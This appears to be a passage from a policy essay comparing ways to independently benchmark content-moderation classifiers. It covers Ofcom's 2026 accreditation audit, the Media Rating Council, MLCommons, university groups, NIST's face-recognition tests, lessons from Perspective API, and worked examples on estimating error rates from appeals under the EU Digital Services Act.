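In May 2026 Ofcom advised the government to adopt the audit without independent tests. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) cites the cost to developers and Ofcom as part of the reason. Ofcom also feared that a more complex process would discourage applications, which are voluntary. Ofcom could not order any platform to use a tool if none gained accreditation, so it wanted standards "no higher than is necessary".

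These reasons make sense for a regulator that needs some accredited tools before it can use its powers. They are much weaker for a public benchmark, which can produce useful results even if every product does badly. Auditors also don't always need a vendor's consent, because they can test many products as ordinary customers.

In response to Ofcom's proposals, the National Crime Agency said that testing every tool on the same data, including real child abuse images, could build trust, but asked who could lawfully supply and store the images. Videntifier, which makes software for matching known images, suggested a standard test database. Other developers worried about the cost of accreditation. Civil liberties groups wanted a human rights assessment and warned that scanning private messages could undermine encryption.

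Another respondent pointed out that a tool built to detect sexual extortion might label an adult's request for abuse images as benign. A general child abuse test would count this as a miss, although the tool was not built to catch such requests. The ten test categories would not have separated the two kinds of tool. A benchmark for moderation services would have the same problem unless vendors declared in advance which harms their products cover.

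Ofcom's reply about common datasets contains the best argument for independent testing. Ofcom wrote that even if developers had to test their software on a particular dataset, it would have no easy way to check that they had done so honestly. A developer could, for example, secretly alter the data or the software's answers to improve the result. But the same doubt applies to the tests that developers choose for themselves, which the audit relies on. Independent testers would remove much of that doubt by running the software themselves.

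The government published its *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. Ofcom may still test a tool's performance on a particular platform before ordering the platform to use it. Such a test could reveal a bad tool, but only after it had been accredited.

### What an audit of documents can establish

Ofcom's draft of the standards, published in May, shows how the audit would work. Assessors ask several questions about each of 16 objectives, such as the quality of the developer's datasets. They give five points for robust and comprehensive evidence, one point for evidence with notable limitations, and none for evidence that is missing or appears misleading. They then convert the points into scores out of 100 and combine the scores for the four principles:

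overall score = 0.3 × technical performance + 0.3 × fairness + 0.3 × robustness + 0.1 × maintainability

A tool must score at least 60 overall and on each principle. It also needs at least 80 on the objective that covers performance measures and at least 40 on every other objective. If the performance objective had four questions, a developer could pass it with robust evidence on three and limited evidence on the fourth.

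These rules are stricter than those Ofcom first proposed, which set no minimum for individual objectives. Developers must now measure their false-alarm rate, and their results must show that the software can detect the relevant content. But the draft sets no maximum for false alarms or misses, because it awards points based on the quality of the evidence.

Such an audit can reveal that a developer never tested for bias, cannot explain where its labels came from, or does not check whether updates make its software worse. Many vendors of content-safety classifiers publish too little for outsiders to learn this. The audit can also cover the developer's procedures for security and customer complaints, which no set of test items would measure.

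It can't show which of two tools makes fewer mistakes. Suppose two developers each report a false-alarm rate of 1%, but one tested its tool on family holiday photographs and the other on legal pornography, which is much harder to tell apart from child abuse images. A careful assessor would notice and score the first developer's dataset lower, but still wouldn't know how often the first tool would flag legal pornography.

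Accreditation may also give buyers a false sense of security. Two children's charities, the NSPCC and the Internet Watch Foundation, wanted it to become a recognised mark of quality. Ofcom replied that accreditation does not mean Ofcom has approved or endorsed a tool, only that it could consider ordering a platform to use that tool. PUBLIC had warned that vendors might use accreditation in their marketing, and that platforms might widely adopt weak tools as a result.

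### The Media Rating Council

Advertising already has an accreditation body, the Media Rating Council (MRC), which dates to US congressional hearings on broadcast ratings in the 1960s. Its members include broadcasters, publishers, platforms, advertisers and agencies. A company seeking accreditation discloses its methods and pays for an audit by an independent accounting firm. A committee of MRC members then reviews the auditor's findings, which remain confidential.

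The MRC's guidelines do not define unsafe content, so accreditation can show that a brand-safety vendor follows its own procedures, but not that its ratings match anyone else's judgement. Two accredited tools can therefore give opposite ratings to the same article.

Unlike outside researchers, the MRC's auditors already work with the vendors' systems and staff, so they could run a withheld test set on those systems and publish the error rates. However, the council would have to change its confidentiality rules, and its members buy and sell the advertising that the ratings affect. Because those members include advertising agencies, a common policy for news sites could also draw scrutiny from the US regulators who have acted against such agreements. A test that used each vendor's own written definitions would carry less risk.

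### MLCommons and university groups

MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate chatbot test, already maintains secret prompts and works with the companies it tests, so it could add guard models more easily than most organisations could start from nothing. But its members include Google and NVIDIA, which develop such models. In its response to Ofcom, Google argued that any outside assessor should have to prove it has no association with developers of moderation technology, which MLCommons could not do with Google as a member.

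A consortium could reduce conflicts of interest by giving outsiders control of the policy, the labels and the decision to publish. It should also disclose who pays for each test. Artificial Analysis disclosed that it had produced its comparison of guard models in partnership with NVIDIA, so readers could take this into account.

University groups are more independent, and they have produced most of the evidence about moderation services. They can publish embarrassing results without a vendor's permission, as long as they respect its terms of use. But they struggle to maintain a benchmark over time, because research grants end, doctoral students leave, and updating an old dataset does less for an academic career than publishing a new one. The 2024 audit of five moderation services took more than a year, and several of those services have since changed or are closing.

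### NIST's tests of face recognition

NIST has tested face-recognition software since 2000. Developers send NIST their compiled software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs that the developers never see. This avoids leaking test items to the developers, which happens when auditors test a hosted service. NIST then publishes error rates for each named algorithm.

In a 2019 study, NIST also compared error rates between demographic groups, testing 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Developers' own reports could not have provided this comparison, because each company would have used different photographs.

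NIST took the photographs from government records such as visa applications and police files, which usually also identify the person. These records may contain mistakes, but whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact. There is no comparable record of whether a joke about immigrants is hateful, so a host would need a written policy and a panel of annotators before it could use NIST's method.

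It would also be risky to have a government institute write that policy. Officials would decide how to label lawful speech, and a new government could press them to change the labels. NIST could avoid this by running tests under policies written by others. But its tests are voluntary, so it would still depend on vendors being willing to hand over their software, and auditors would still have to check that customers get the version NIST tested.

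| Host | Independence from vendors | Access to products | Main source of money | Likely lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom or a similar regulator | High | Voluntary applications | Regulator's budget | Long, if the law and funding last |
| Media Rating Council | Mixed; vendors pay for their audits | Very good for brand-safety tools | Vendors and members | Long; founded in the 1960s |
| MLCommons | Mixed; members include developers | Good, through agreed channels | Members and sponsors | Uncertain; founded in 2020 |
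| University groups | Usually high | Ordinary accounts and downloadable models | Research grants | Often a few years |
| NIST | High | Software submitted by developers | US government | Long; face tests began in 2000 |

No host in the table is strong in every column, but several organisations could divide the work according to their strengths. University groups and the communities concerned could write the policies and supply the labels. A laboratory that works like NIST could store the withheld items and run downloadable guard models, and MRC auditors could test brand-safety tools inside the vendors' systems. Somebody would still have to coordinate and pay for the work.

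### Lessons from Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues' ten requirements for a successor to Perspective API are meant for measurement tools that a research field owns itself. One is that the same tool should not both label training data and grade the models trained on it. NIST and the MRC could easily follow this, since neither sells a classifier. MLCommons would have to prevent its members from training their products on the withheld labels. A university group would need to withhold some of its labels, because it could not stop vendors from training on the ones it published.

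The researchers also want scores to reflect how much annotators agree. NIST's experience with face recognition is little help with this. A benchmark host would have to keep every annotator's vote, as several university groups already do. MRC auditors could use these votes, but they currently check a vendor's procedures.

Perspective's problems with undocumented annotators, unannounced updates and opaque access rules suggest that a host should also publish its annotators' relevant backgrounds, a history of changes and its access rules. Ofcom planned to publish its pass marks and a list of accredited tools, but withholding the names of its datasets would have made the results harder to interpret. The MRC's confidential audits would cause a similar problem.

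As Perspective's closure shows, the host also needs a plan for who would run the benchmark if it no longer could. It could deposit an encrypted copy of the items, labels and scoring software with a second institution, which would take over if the host ran out of money. Such a plan matters most for a university group, but a government could also end a public programme.

### What official accuracy figures offer instead

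Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools in their content moderation reports. Very large platforms must also break these figures down by official EU language. Google suggested that Ofcom align its scheme with these figures, and Ofcom agreed that developers could submit them as evidence.

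But the Act does not define accuracy or specify how to measure it. Suppose software removes 10,000 posts in one language, users appeal against 500 of the removals, and the platform restores 200 posts. The platform could report an error rate of 2% (the share of removals it reversed) or 40% (the share of appeals that succeeded). Another platform might have staff check a random sample of removals and report the share they considered wrong, and readers could not compare the three figures.

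Successful appeals do set a lower bound on wrongful removals. If the platform in the example was right to restore the 200 posts, at least 2% of its removals were wrong. The true share could be much higher, because many people never appeal. If the platform was also right to reject the other 300 appeals, the most that can be said is:

200 / 10,000 ≤ share of removals that were wrong ≤ 9,700 / 10,000

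The share therefore lies between 2% and 97%. The lower bound is also a poor way to compare groups. Suppose 10% of removals are wrong in both Finnish and Maltese, but Finnish speakers successfully appeal half of the wrongful removals and Maltese speakers a tenth. The lower bound would be 5% for Finnish and 1% for Maltese, so the software would seem to treat Maltese speakers better.

A random sample would narrow the range. If independent reviewers checked 500 of the 9,500 removals that nobody had appealed and found 50 mistakes, about 950 of those removals were probably wrong. Adding the 200 successful appeals gives an estimate that 11.5% of all removals were wrong. That share depends on how common harmful posts are. To calculate the false-alarm and miss rates, the platform would also need to sample the posts its software left up.
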